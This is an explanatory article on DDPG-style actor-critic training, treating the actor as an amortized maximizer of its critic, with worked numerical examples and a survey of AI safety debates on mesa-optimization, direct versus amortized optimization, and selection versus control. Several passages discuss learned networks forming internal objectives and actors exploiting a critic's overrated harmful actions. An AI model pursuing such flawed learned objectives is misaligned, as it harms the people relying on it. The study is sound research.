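# Actor-Critic Policies as Amortized Maximization of a Learned Critic

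## How an actor is trained to output its critic's best action

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical reward. Actor-critic methods do this by training two functions, nowadays both neural networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow an action in a given situation, and the actor chooses the action. In deterministic policy gradient methods, one type of actor-critic method, training pushes the actor's output toward the action the critic scores highest. The trained actor then replaces a search over possible actions at every decision. Engineers use these methods mostly for control problems with continuous actions, such as setting the torques in a robot's joints.

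A trained actor tends to output actions that its critic scores highly, but it doesn't compare alternatives while it runs. Actors like this have become a test case for AI safety researchers, who disagree about whether such a network is itself an optimizer and whether it aims at the score it was trained to increase. Much of the dispute depends on the details of training, particularly what information about the critic reaches the actor and when.

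### States, actions and Q-values

*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) introduces the terms of reinforcement learning by comparing it with supervised learning, in which a model maps inputs to predictions. In reinforcement learning, the input is the state, s, the output is the action, a, and the model is called the policy. After each action, the environment produces a new state and a reward, r, which is a single number. This repeats until the episode ends. For a robot arm, the state might be the angles and speeds of the joints, the action might be the torques the motors apply, and the reward might measure how close the hand is to its target.

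The goal is to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over the whole episode. Practitioners usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its original value. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It can differ sharply from the immediate reward. For example, if an obstacle blocks the direct route, swinging the arm away from the target may have the highest Q-value even though it reduces the immediate reward.

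The true Q-values are unknown, so a network called the critic estimates them from experience. It takes a state and an action and returns one number, the estimated Q-value. The actor, written μ(s), is a network that takes a state and returns an action, and θ stands for its weights, the network's adjustable numbers. The critic's maximum in a given state is the action to which the critic gives the highest Q-value, which may not be the action with the highest true Q-value.

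### The cost of finding the best-scoring action

When there are only a few discrete actions, an agent needs only a critic to choose the best one. As Jaeger and Geiger explain, designers usually build the critic network to output the scores of all actions at once, so the agent can find the exact maximum by running the network once and comparing the scores. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels, works this way and has no actor.

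A torque, however, can take any value in a range, so its values can't all be compared one by one. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, considered dividing the range into a few settings. With three settings per joint, an arm with seven joints already has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. With ten, it has ten million. Dividing the range also loses information about the structure of the action space, such as the fact that nearly equal torques have nearly equal effects.

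The other obvious approach is to run a numerical optimizer, which starts from some action and adjusts it in small steps until the critic's score stops rising. Lillicrap and colleagues rejected this as too slow for large networks, because the optimizer would have to run afresh at every time step. OpenAI's teaching page *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* calls it "a painfully expensive subroutine". The optimizer would also have to run while the critic is being trained, because training requires an estimate of the best action in the next state for every stored experience in every batch.

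Deterministic policy gradient methods avoid both searches by training a second network, the actor μ, so that Q(s, μ(s)) comes close to the maximum of Q(s, a) over all a. They then use μ(s) wherever the algorithm needs the best action.

### The deterministic policy gradient

Consider one state s, and hold the critic fixed. The actor's output has the score Q(s, μ(s)). A small change in a weight θ changes the action, and the change in the action changes the score. By the chain rule of calculus the two effects multiply:

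slope of the score with respect to θ = (slope of Q with respect to a, at a = μ(s)) × (slope of μ(s) with respect to θ)

The critic's slope gives the direction in which changing the action raises the score fastest. The actor's slope converts that direction into a change in the actor's weights. When the action has many components, the critic's slope is a vector and the actor's slope is a matrix with one entry for each pair of weight and action component, but the rule is the same. The method suits continuous actions because it requires the critic's output to vary smoothly with the action.

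Different states call for different changes to the same weights, so the algorithm averages over states:

∇θ J = average over s of [ ∇θ μ(s) × ∇a Q(s, a), at a = μ(s) ]

Here J is the actor's expected discounted return from the start, and ∇ means "the slope with respect to". *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Silver, Lever and colleagues, 2014) proved that this expression is exactly the slope of J. Researchers had previously believed that this slope did not exist for a deterministic policy, or could not be obtained without a model of the environment.

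Changing θ changes the action in the present state and all later actions, and therefore which states the program visits. The formula needs no separate term for this change in states if its average is taken over the right states. To see why, let V(s) = Q(s, μ(s)) be the value of state s under the actor. A change in θ affects V(s) through the present action, which contributes the product of slopes above, and through all later actions, which contribute γ times the expected change in V at the next state. That change splits in the same two ways. Unrolling the recursion gives a sum of products of slopes, one for each state that the actor goes on to visit, with later states discounted. The average in the formula must therefore run over the states that the actor itself visits, weighted by the discount.

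Silver and colleagues also proved that the older gradient for stochastic policies, which output a probability distribution over actions, approaches this formula as the distribution's spread shrinks to zero. Estimating the deterministic gradient can take fewer samples because it averages only over states, rather than over both states and actions. On a test problem with a quadratic cost and 50 action dimensions, their deterministic method outperformed the stochastic one by several orders of magnitude. It also learned to steer a simulated octopus arm with 20 action variables, reaching a good solution in all ten runs.

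### One round of DDPG

Lillicrap and colleagues adapted this method to deep neural networks as deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG combines the formula above with two techniques from DQN: a store of past experience and slowly updated copies of the networks. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Act with noise. The program feeds the current state to the actor, adds a random number to each component of the output, and carries out the result. Without noise a deterministic actor would try too few alternatives. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that drifts smoothly from step to step, whereas OpenAI recommends plain independent Gaussian noise as simpler and just as good.

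2. Store the experience. The state, the action, the reward and the next state go into a replay buffer, which discards its oldest entries when full. The default buffer in OpenAI's implementation holds a million entries. The algorithm then draws a random batch from the buffer (100 entries by default), so that consecutive and therefore similar moments do not dominate an update.

3. Update the critic. For each entry in the batch the algorithm computes a target, y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′)), where s′ is the next state and Q′ and μ′ are the slow copies of the critic and the actor. It then adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. Suppose the reward was 2, γ is 0.9, and the slow copies put the value of the next state at 10. The target is 2 + 9 = 11, and a critic that currently outputs 8 moves some way toward 11. The practice of training an estimate on a target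 that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping.

4. Update the actor. The algorithm takes the states in the batch and computes what the actor would do in them now. The stored actions play no part in this step. With the critic's weights held constant, it finds the critic's slope at each of those outputs, multiplies by the actor's slope, averages, and moves θ a small step uphill.

5. Update the slow copies. Each weight of a copy moves a small fraction τ of the way toward its current counterpart. With τ = 0.005, a copy needs about 140 updates to close half of a fixed difference.

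Without the slow copies, each update to the critic also moves the target it is trained toward, and its estimates can diverge. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed the copies, learning was very poor in many environments. With the copies and a technique for rescaling the networks' inputs, one set of hyperparameters worked for more than 20 simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, walking and driving a car. In many of these tasks, some training runs produced a better policy than a planning algorithm that had full access to the simulator's physics.

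The method has changed little since. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) proposes a different way to sample experience from the buffer but keeps the actor, the critic and their slowly updated copies. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), about controlling an underwater robot that follows pipelines, uses the same update equations, with τ = 0.005 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.10.

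The critic influences the actor only by changing its weights, not by giving it scores as input. Each change is computed from the critic's slope at the single action the actor currently outputs in each state, so the actor can settle on a local maximum, an action better than its neighbours but worse than some distant one. The actor also supplies the action in the critic's target. Strictly, then, the critic learns the value of following the current actor, which is how Lillicrap and colleagues describe it. OpenAI describes the same critic as an approximation to the value of acting optimally. The two descriptions would agree if the actor always output the action the critic scores highest, and they differ to the extent that it falls short.

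### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem of Silver and colleagues applies when the formula uses the current actor's true Q-function and averages over the states that this actor visits. If the functions are also smooth enough for the slopes to exist, a small enough step along the formula improves performance unless the slope is already zero. DDPG does not use the true Q-function or average over the states its current actor visits.

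DDPG trains its actor on states from the replay buffer, which earlier versions of the actor filled while acting with noise, so the data are "off-policy". For a fixed collection of states, the slope of average performance has two parts: the product of slopes at each state, and the effect of θ on the value of everything that follows. In the on-policy proof, the second part became the weighting of later states. Here the buffer fixes the weighting in advance, so the second part remains, and DDPG drops it. Silver and colleagues defended the omission by analogy with an earlier result by Degris and colleagues for stochastic policies. However, Zhang, Chen and Yao (2019), in *ACE*, point to an erratum that restricts the earlier result to policies stored as tables and to certain linear ones, and they conclude that no guarantee of improvement for DDPG was known when they wrote.

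The other departure is that a learned critic replaces the true Q-function. Silver and colleagues warn that the actor's update may then not point uphill. A critic's scores can be nearly right while their slope with respect to the action is wrong, and the update uses only the slope. They identify a class of "compatible" critics that leave the gradient intact. Such a critic's score must be a linear function of the action's deviation from the actor's output, with coefficients built from the slopes of that output with respect to the actor's parameters. The critic must also be fitted to minimize the squared error in its slope. Their experiments met the linearity condition but only approximated the error-minimization condition, because unbiased samples of the true slope are hard to get.

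A compatible critic is linear in the action, so over an unbounded range it has no maximum for the actor to find. Silver and colleagues accept this and recommend such a critic as a local guide to which way the actor should move. DDPG's critic is a deep network and can have peaks that an actor could reach, but it does not meet the conditions under which the theorem justifies the update as a way of improving real performance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method's practical success may come instead from gradient ascent on the critic itself. The account of the actor as an amortized maximizer also starts from this gradient ascent.

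### Amortized optimization

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses the term "amortized" for methods that spread the computation of optimization over many similar problems. Each problem has a context x, and its solution is the y that minimizes an objective f(y; x). One trains a model on contexts drawn from some distribution to output an approximate solution for any context it receives, instead of solving each problem separately. The full specification consists of the objective, the set of possible solutions, the set of contexts, their distribution, the model, and its training loss.

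Deterministic policy gradient methods fit the definition directly, and Amos lists DDPG as an example. The context is the state, the solution is an action, and the model is the actor. The objective is the negative Q-value, because Amos defines the problem as minimization and reinforcement learning maximizes the Q-value. The distribution of contexts is the distribution of states in training, which in practice comes from the replay buffer.

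There are two ways to train such a model. One is to solve some of the problems by conventional means and train the model to reproduce the solutions, which Amos calls regression-based learning. In control, this is behavioral cloning, where the network learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. The other is to put the model's output into the objective and follow the objective's gradient, which requires no solved examples. Amos calls this objective-based learning. The actor update in DDPG is an example, so the actor learns without ever being shown a best action.

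Solved examples give global information because each one shows where the best solution lies. But they can take a lot of computation to produce, and they work poorly as targets when a problem has several equally good solutions. If passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, a network trained by squared error to copy both may output the average and hit the obstacle. The objective's gradient easily handles equally good solutions and takes little computation, but it gives only local information, so following it can lead to a local optimum.

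Amos points out that training a model on the objective by gradient steps is identical to solving the optimization problem by gradient steps in one limiting case. In that case there is only one context and the model consists only of its output, so θ is the action. With many contexts (here, states) and a shared network, each step instead updates weights that determine the actions for all states, so the search for good actions happens during training rather than when the actor chooses an action.

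Once trained, an actor can produce actions much faster than an optimizer run on the critic from scratch. Amos compared the two on a simulated humanoid with 45 state variables and 17 joint torques, using Adam, a standard gradient-based optimizer. For a batch of 1,000 states, the actor took 0.65 milliseconds and was about 1,000 times faster than Adam. This comparison leaves out the time needed to train the actor, which is made up only if the actor is then used for enough decisions.

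What the saving may cost is accuracy. The amortization gap is the shortfall of the model's output against the best solution, measured by the objective. For an actor in state s it is

gap(s) = (highest value of Q(s, a) over all a) − Q(s, μ(s))

The gap is never negative, and it is zero only where the actor outputs a best-scoring action. Amos takes the term from work on variational autoencoders, generative models in which one network amortizes statistical inference. Because the gap is measured by the critic's scores, a small gap means only that the actor agrees with the critic. If the critic overestimates a bad action enough to score it highest, an actor with no gap will take it.

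### A worked example with two states

A small example that can be solved by hand shows the mechanism. Suppose the critic is Q(s, a) = −(a − s²)² and the only two states, s = 1 and s = 2, occur equally often. The highest score in each state is 0, which the actor gets by outputting a = 1 in state 1 and a = 4 in state 2. The actor outputs a = θs, where θ is its only weight.

The critic's slope with respect to the action is −2(a − s²), and the actor's slope with respect to θ is s. At θ = 0 the actor outputs 0 in both states. The product of the two slopes is 2 × 1 = 2 in state 1 and 8 × 2 = 16 in state 2, so the average is 9. For any θ, the average is 9 − 5θ. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves θ from 0 to 0.9, and later updates continue as follows.

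| θ | Action in state 1 (best: 1) | Action in state 2 (best: 4) | Average score | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −8.50 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | −2.43 | 4.5 |
| 1.35 | 1.35 | 2.7 | −0.91 | 2.25 |
| 1.575 | 1.575 | 3.15 | −0.53 | 1.125 |
| 1.8 (limit) | 1.8 | 3.6 | −0.40 | 0 |

Training converges to θ = 1.8. The actor then outputs 1.8 where the best action is 1, and 3.6 where it is 4, so the amortization gap is 0.64 in state 1 and 0.16 in state 2. Further training changes nothing because the gradients from the two states are equal and opposite, with state 1 lowering the weight and state 2 raising it. After one step, the actor's output in state 1 was 0.9, much closer to the best action than the final 1.8, but later training improved state 2 by more than it worsened state 1.

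This shortfall comes from the form of the actor, because no straight line through the origin passes through both best actions. Local maxima play no role, since the critic has a single peak in each state. An actor with one more weight, a = θs + c, outputs both best actions when θ = 3 and c = −2, so its gap is zero in both states. But an actor that fits the training states perfectly can still have a gap in other states. In a third state, s = 3, which was not in training, this actor would output 7, while the critic's best action is 9, and the gap would be 4.

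The result also depends on how often each state occurs. If state 1 occurred three times as often as state 2, the weight would settle at about 1.57, and state 2 would have the larger gap. In DDPG, these proportions depend on the contents of the replay buffer and change during training.

Regression on solved examples would also give θ = 1.8, but only because this critic's score is a squared distance from the best action. If the critic were four times as steep in state 1, the best actions would still be 1 and 4, so regression would still give 1.8. Ascent on the score would give 1.5, because errors in state 1 would lower the score more, and the average gap would be 1.0 instead of regression's 1.36. An actor trained on the critic's gradient thus reflects how much each error lowers the score, as well as where the best actions lie.

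For simplicity, the example keeps the critic fixed, whereas DDPG updates it after every batch. Jaeger and Geiger note that with a fixed dataset one can train the critic to convergence before training the actor, which would match the example. When the program collects its own data, it is more common to alternate between updating the critic and the actor, so the critic's best action keeps changing while the actor learns to output it.

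### Stochastic actors and baseline critics

Soft actor-critic (SAC) extends the scheme to actors that output a probability distribution. For each state, the actor outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, and the program draws the action from it. Training maximizes the critic's score plus a bonus for randomness, which keeps the actor exploring and encourages it to spread its probability evenly over equally good actions. The critic's slope still reaches the actor's weights through the reparametrization trick. The program writes the action as the mean plus the spread times a random number drawn independently of the network, then differentiates as before with that number held constant. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower score to guard against overestimation.

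In Amos's terms, the SAC actor amortizes a slightly different problem. Its target in each state is a distribution over actions, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its score. Amos shows that when a policy maximizes only the expected score, shrinking its distribution to a single point recovers the original problem of finding the critic's maximum.

Many other actor-critic algorithms use the critic differently. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers have used to train game-playing programs, control drones and tune large language models. Its critic estimates V(s), the expected return from a state, and does not take an action as input, so the actor has no slope with respect to the action to follow and no best-scoring action to output. The actor learns from the results of the actions it tried. If the critic predicts a return of 5 from some state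 and the action taken there leads to a return of 7, the update raises that action's probability in proportion to the difference of 2. A return of 4 would have lowered it. The critic's prediction serves as a baseline, which makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. PPO also uses the critic to estimate rewards beyond the collected experience, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to push an action's probability more than about 20 percent from its value when the program gathered the data.

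The description of the actor as an amortized maximizer of its critic therefore applies to DDPG, SAC and related algorithms, but not automatically to a language model trained with PPO, even though that model also had a critic during training.

Once training ends, the standard actor in the DDPG family runs without the critic. The program stops adding noise, computes μ(s) in one forward pass, and takes that action. (Iterative actors are an exception, because they use the critic's gradient to choose each action.) OpenAI's implementation saves both networks but needs only the actor and the state to compute an action. Jaeger and Geiger point out that because the critic is needed only in training, designers can give it information that will be unavailable later, such as the correct answers or a simulator's internal variables. The actor then learns to approximate the maximum of a function without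 receiving all of its inputs.

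## The view that only search at decision time is optimization

On one view in AI safety, a system optimizes only if it searches among options while deciding. By this test, training a DDPG actor is optimization and running the trained actor is not.

### A definition based on internal structure

The best-known version of the view comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through network weights for ones that lower a loss function, as does a planning program, which searches through plans. If training produces a network that runs such a search itself, they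 call the network a mesa-optimizer. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) questions their decision to exclude systems that steer toward an outcome without this kind of search.

Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only the cap's designer searched for a way to do that. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues say that training optimizes image classifiers for low error, but that the classifiers generally don't optimize anything when they label a picture.

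Evan Hubinger defended this focus on internals in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Two networks that behave identically throughout training may behave very differently in new situations if one searches for actions that serve an objective and the other has learned rules of thumb. A definition based on behaviour would also make it hard to estimate how often training produces networks that search, since that depends on how simple a search is to encode and how easily gradient descent finds it.

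Hubinger's example is a network trained on mazes that have a green arrow at the exit. If someone later moves the arrow to the middle of a maze, the network might go to the exit or to the arrow, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in training. But a network that doesn't search could also have learned to head for green arrows. The example is therefore a good reason to look inside networks, but a weaker reason to look for search in particular.

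### The definition applied to a single-pass actor

The definition requires a system to search through a space of options. A single-pass actor that controls an arm with seven joints doesn't do this. It passes the state through its layers and produces one set of torques, and nothing in its design generates a second candidate. The actor could output any combination of seven torques within range, but that isn't enough to meet the definition, since every function has a set of possible outputs.

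A single-pass actor produces only one action, so it has no candidates to compare when it acts. Comparison does happen in training, through the critic's slope. A DQN agent, by contrast, scores every discrete action and takes the highest, so a literal reading of the definition makes it an optimizer, if a trivial one. Hubinger and colleagues don't seem to read it that way. They suggest that a DQN agent good at chess would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search inside its network, and that this would make it a mesa-optimizer. Whichever reading is right, a single-pass actor is further from the definition than DQN is, because its purpose is to avoid taking the maximum.

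The remaining requirement is that the system represent an objective internally. The critic is an explicit objective, but it is a separate network, and the trained actor runs without it. The critic shaped the actor's weights during training, roughly as a designer's wish to prevent leaks shapes a bottle cap. To represent an objective itself, the actor would need an internal quantity that rates possible actions and affects which one it outputs. Training could produce such a quantity but doesn't have to.

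This verdict depends on what counts as part of the system. The actor, the critic and the update rule together form an optimizer, because the update rule searches for actor weights that produce actions the critic scores highly. An iterative actor and the critic it consults together search at every decision.

Amos makes a similar distinction that is easier to check. A "fully-amortized" model has no access to the objective when it produces a solution, while a "semi-amortized" model does, typically over several steps. To apply this test to an actor, one can read the program and see whether the actor calls the critic. The 2019 test is harder to apply because an actor cut off from its critic could still have learned its own search and objective. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and that it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one.

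They do give reasons to expect rules of thumb in a case like this. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, so it tends to be better to do the optimizing in training. A limit on running time also favors optimizing in training, and speed at decision time is the main reason for having an actor.

The variety of the task also matters, and Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of how. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of remaining options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training has 1,000 bits to divide among N types of situation that each need a different policy. Suppose also that learning an internal search uses 300 of those bits, and that the search then adds 20 bits in every situation.

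| Types of situation (N) | Bits per situation, rules of thumb only | Bits per situation, with a learned search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 / 10 = 100 | 700 / 10 + 20 = 90 |
| 100 | 1,000 / 100 = 10 | 700 / 100 + 20 = 27 |

The search is worth learning once there are more than 15 types of situation. A robot that repeats one task in similar conditions faces few types, so the model predicts an actor made of rules of thumb. Chess has many types, and chess programs do search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes how the leading engines Stockfish 16 and Leela Chess Zero combine search with networks that estimate the value of positions. However, programmers wrote the search in those engines, so they aren't examples of a network learning to search.

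### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge drew a similar distinction using ideas from Bayesian statistics. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) classifies reinforcement learning algorithms by whether they optimize afresh for each state ("iterative") or learn a function that maps states directly to actions or Q-values ("amortised"). It also separates algorithms that choose a whole sequence of actions (a plan) from those that choose one action at a time (a policy).

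| | Iterative | Amortised |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | The cross-entropy method and other planners | Almost unexplored |
| Policies | Iterative linear-quadratic regulators, from control theory | Policy gradients, Q-learning, soft actor-critic |

Model-free methods, which learn to act without a model that predicts the environment, are mostly amortised, and planning methods are mostly iterative. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Millidge describes the match between these two distinctions as fairly clean but not perfect.

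Millidge's blog post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* (2022) applied the distinction to AI safety and renamed the iterative side "direct optimization". A direct optimizer works out its response when it meets a situation. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, builds a new tree of possible moves for every move it makes. An amortized optimizer starts from a dataset of problems with their solutions, learns a function from one to the other, and afterwards only evaluates that function. Writing x for a problem, z for its solution and φ for the weights of a network f, the two formulas are:

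direct: z* = the z that minimizes KL[ q(z; x) ‖ p(x, z) ]

amortized: φ* = the φ that minimizes the average of L(z*, f(x)) over the pairs (x, z*) in the dataset

KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the direct formula finds the best approximation q for a single problem. L is the penalty when the network's output differs from the recorded solution.

These versions include corrections from commenters on the post. Millidge had originally written that the network should maximize its loss, and he had put the solution on the left-hand side of the amortized formula, although the minimization yields the network's weights. One commenter also objected that the direct formula compares a distribution over solutions with a joint distribution over solutions and data. This is harmless, because the joint distribution only adds a term that doesn't depend on q, so the best q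 is the same. The same commenter suggested a simpler formula for planning, which chooses the option with the lowest loss when the problem arrives. For control with a critic, this means finding the action with the highest Q(s, a) at every step.

Millidge classes model-free reinforcement learning, including Q-learning and policy gradients, as amortized. Q-learning fits a little awkwardly, because a DQN agent amortizes the calculation of the action scores but still takes a maximum over them at every step. A single-pass actor amortizes the maximum as well.

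Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. AlphaGo, for example, uses learned networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions within a tree search. Millidge thinks people do something similar, acting mostly out of habit but planning when a problem is new and important. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* (2023), a commentary on the post, treats direct and amortized optimization as two ends of a spectrum.

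### Why the line might matter

In the worked example, the actor with two weights fitted both training states perfectly but output 7 in a new state where the critic's best action was 9, because it could only extend the line it had learned. A program that searched the critic's scores in that state would output 9, even though neither the state nor the action had appeared in training. Given a different critic, the program would also change its next action, whereas a single-pass actor would need more training.

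Millidge argues more generally that a direct optimizer with enough computation can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortized policy is limited by how well its network generalizes, and Millidge doubts that neural networks can generalize accurately very far from their training data. Amortized methods also need much more data. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, but an amortized one would have to train on millions of games.

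Research on experimental design supports part of this view. *Step-DAD* (2025) studies policies that are trained on simulated experiments and then choose each real experiment in a series. If the real world differs from the simulation, a fully amortized policy cannot revise itself as results come in. *Step-DAD* proposes training the policy further during the experiment, which gives up some of the speed of amortization.

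Search doesn't always help, though, because it depends on the quality of the scores it uses. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026) reports that in one tested configuration of Cosmos Policy, a robot-control model, the selector did worse than picking candidates at random. In *LePlanner* (2026), a controller that amortizes part of the planning succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of trials and beat the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples action sequences and keeps the best, on all four tasks tested. On one task, the cross-entropy method's success rate ranged from 34 to 90 percent depending on how often it replanned. These results show that a planner can give up much of its search without losing performance on the tasks it was built for, but not that a single-pass actor would do as well, since LePlanner's controller is iterative.

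### Unlimited computation and safety

Millidge also argues that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would match the distribution of solutions in its data as closely as the data allow. If the data give little probability to dangerous behaviour, more computation should therefore make an amortized system safer, and the main risk is that it generalizes wrongly. Millidge thinks the safety of a powerful direct optimizer depends entirely on the reward function, whereas the safety of an amortized one also depends on the choice of data.

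One commenter replied that the data may already contain the bad solutions. In reinforcement learning, extra computation goes largely into gathering more experience. With unlimited experience, the program would find the same harmful strategies as a direct optimizer, unless its exploration method avoided them. Removing those strategies from the data could be as hard as keeping a search from finding them. This objection is strong for agents that generate their own data, as DDPG does, but weaker for a network trained on a fixed set of human examples.

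Another commenter objected that "everything can be phrased as distribution modelling", so the description can't make a system harmless. Given a dataset showing how a superintelligent system should act, one could train a network to imitate it. Millidge's claim does rule out some capabilities, however. According to the post, a language model trained on today's internet can't be relied on to write a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment, because a better model of today's text only gets closer to what people would write now. But this limit comes from the data, so an amortized network trained on superhuman solutions would reproduce superhuman behaviour, good or bad.

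Millidge also expects that developers could characterize an amortized system's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs before releasing it, partly because performance improves predictably with model and dataset size. A commenter doubted that trends measured on familiar inputs reveal much about unfamiliar ones, since no one can list all the ways inputs might be unfamiliar. The post contains no evidence that would settle this.

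Millidge was more worried in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem* (2025), which describes purely amortized pretrained models as an easy case for alignment but warns that online reinforcement learning is producing agents that combine direct and amortized optimization. Millidge's 2022 post had classed model-free reinforcement learning as amortized. These statements are compatible if the new agents also plan while they run, for example by writing out their reasoning, which the 2022 post already called a basic form of direct optimization.

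### Could an actor search within one pass?

The safety claims depend on an amortized network containing no search of its own. Millidge discusses this assumption in a postscript and thinks current architectures make a powerful internal search difficult, because a forward pass has a fixed number of steps and no loops or branches. A commenter thought this overconfident, because feed-forward networks can compute a very wide range of functions and nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs.

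A network could do a small search without a loop. It could compute three candidate actions side by side, score each of them in its next layers and output the best. Its width would limit how many candidates it could consider, and its depth would limit how many times it could revise them. A long search is therefore implausible in a small actor, but a short one is possible. Only examining trained networks can show whether they contain one.

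Good performance doesn't show whether a network is an optimizer either. In the worked example, the critic's best action was always s². A network that had learned to square its input would output the best action in every state, including new ones, without comparing actions. By the 2019 definition it would not be an optimizer, although its actions would be identical to those of a perfect searcher with the same critic unless that critic changed.

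Hubinger and colleagues expect networks that can store and recall information to be more likely to learn to search, because they can spread the work over many steps. The standard DDPG actor keeps nothing from one step to the next, but a language model reads its own earlier output as it writes. A language model that reasons at length before it answers may therefore be an optimizer even if a single-pass actor isn't.

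### An actor has no dataset of solutions

Millidge's formula for amortized optimization assumes a dataset of solved problems. That fits behavioral cloning but not a DDPG actor, which follows the critic's slope instead. Millidge acknowledges that solutions are hard to obtain in reinforcement learning, and that policy gradient methods estimate the direction of improvement without computing a solution. The amortised objective in the 2020 paper by Millidge and colleagues fits actor-critic methods better because it needs no target solutions. It averages expected reward plus a bonus for randomness over the data. Soft actor-critic closely matches this objective, and DDPG closely matches it with the bonus removed from the objective.

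A DDPG actor therefore still counts as amortized, since training fits one set of weights to many states in advance. But Millidge's claim about unlimited computation doesn't carry over to it. With more training, a network that imitates recorded solutions gets closer to those solutions, including their mistakes, whereas an actor that follows the critic's slope gets closer to the critic's maximum, if the network is flexible enough and doesn't get stuck at a local maximum. Such an actor would eventually choose the same action as a direct optimizer with the same critic in the states that training covers, but the two would still differ in other states.

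A comment on the post about language models raises the same issue. Developers can train a language model by reinforcement learning using a reward model, a network that scores answers. They can also leave the language model unchanged, generate several answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. The commenter treats these as amortized and direct uses of the same scores, but notes that the first doesn't quite fit Millidge's definition because it uses no dataset of solutions. To make it fit, developers could collect the highest-scoring answers and train the model to imitate them. *GoldenStart* (2026) applies a related idea to control. It trains a generative model to supply good inputs to a policy directly, instead of drawing many random inputs and keeping the one whose action has the highest Q-value.

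The difference matters for safety because carefully chosen examples restrict an actor less than they restrict an imitator. DDPG's actor update does not use the stored actions. It moves the actor's output in the direction that raises the critic's score, which may be toward an action nobody has tried. If the critic overrates that action, the actor can learn to take it even though every recorded action was harmless. If the program keeps collecting data, it will try the action and the critic can learn from the result, but a fixed dataset provides no such correction. The quality of the score therefore matters for a DDPG actor much as it does for a direct optimizer, even if the actor never searches.

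## The view that steering without search is also optimization

On the opposing view, reliably steering toward an outcome is also optimization, even without search, so a single-pass actor can optimize. For example, a robot that keeps its balance when someone pushes it is steering toward an outcome, whether or not its program compares possible torques.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski set out the distinction behind this view in *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, had proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski noticed that this space can be of two very different types.

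A selection process can produce any option in the space, find out how good it is, and try another. Most optimization algorithms work this way. A bad trial wastes only time, because trying one option doesn't change the quality of the others and only the final output counts. A control process follows a single path. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and adjusts its course. It can't go back to try another route, so other routes exist only in an observer's account of what might have happened. Every move affects both the result and the moves available later.

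Selection and control lie on a spectrum set by how hard it is to check an option. If checking is very easy, a program can check every option and output the best. As checking gets harder, the program has to choose more cleverly what to check, and when checking is impossible, it must output one option unchecked, which is pure control. A single-pass actor is in that position because it can't query the critic while it runs. Its training could query the critic as often as necessary, so DDPG uses selection to build a controller. Demski thinks this arrangement is very common, and evolution is another example.

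Demski's examples run from objects that just sit there to programs that plan:

| System | How it affects the outcome | Does it compare options? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Blocks the opening, with no meaningful sensors or actuators | No |
| Thermostat | Senses the temperature and corrects it | No |
| Plant | Responds to its surroundings in many ways, with no apparent explicit target | No |
| Guided missile | Tracks its target with a simple model and steers by formula | Probably not |
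| Chess program | Evaluates many moves before making each one | Yes |

Only the chess program clearly meets the 2019 definition. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before that point, and doesn't want to reserve the word "optimization" for selection. A plant achieves complicated things in complicated environments, and a definition that groups it with bottle caps leaves out something powerful. But Demski doesn't claim there is one true distinction, and recommends studying the safety implications of each kind of system separately.

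### An actor that balances a robot

Suppose a robot's tilt grows by 20 percent per time step when its motor is off, and the motor's torque adds directly to the tilt:

new tilt = 1.2 × tilt + torque

Suppose also that the trained actor outputs a torque of −0.7 × tilt. Each step then halves the tilt. If someone pushes the robot to 8 degrees, the tilt goes to 4, 2 and then 1. With the motor off, it would go to 9.6, 11.5 and 13.8. If someone pushes the robot again during the recovery, the same multiplication brings it back from whatever tilt it has reached. If the reward is highest when the robot is upright, the actor moves it to a state of higher value at each step.

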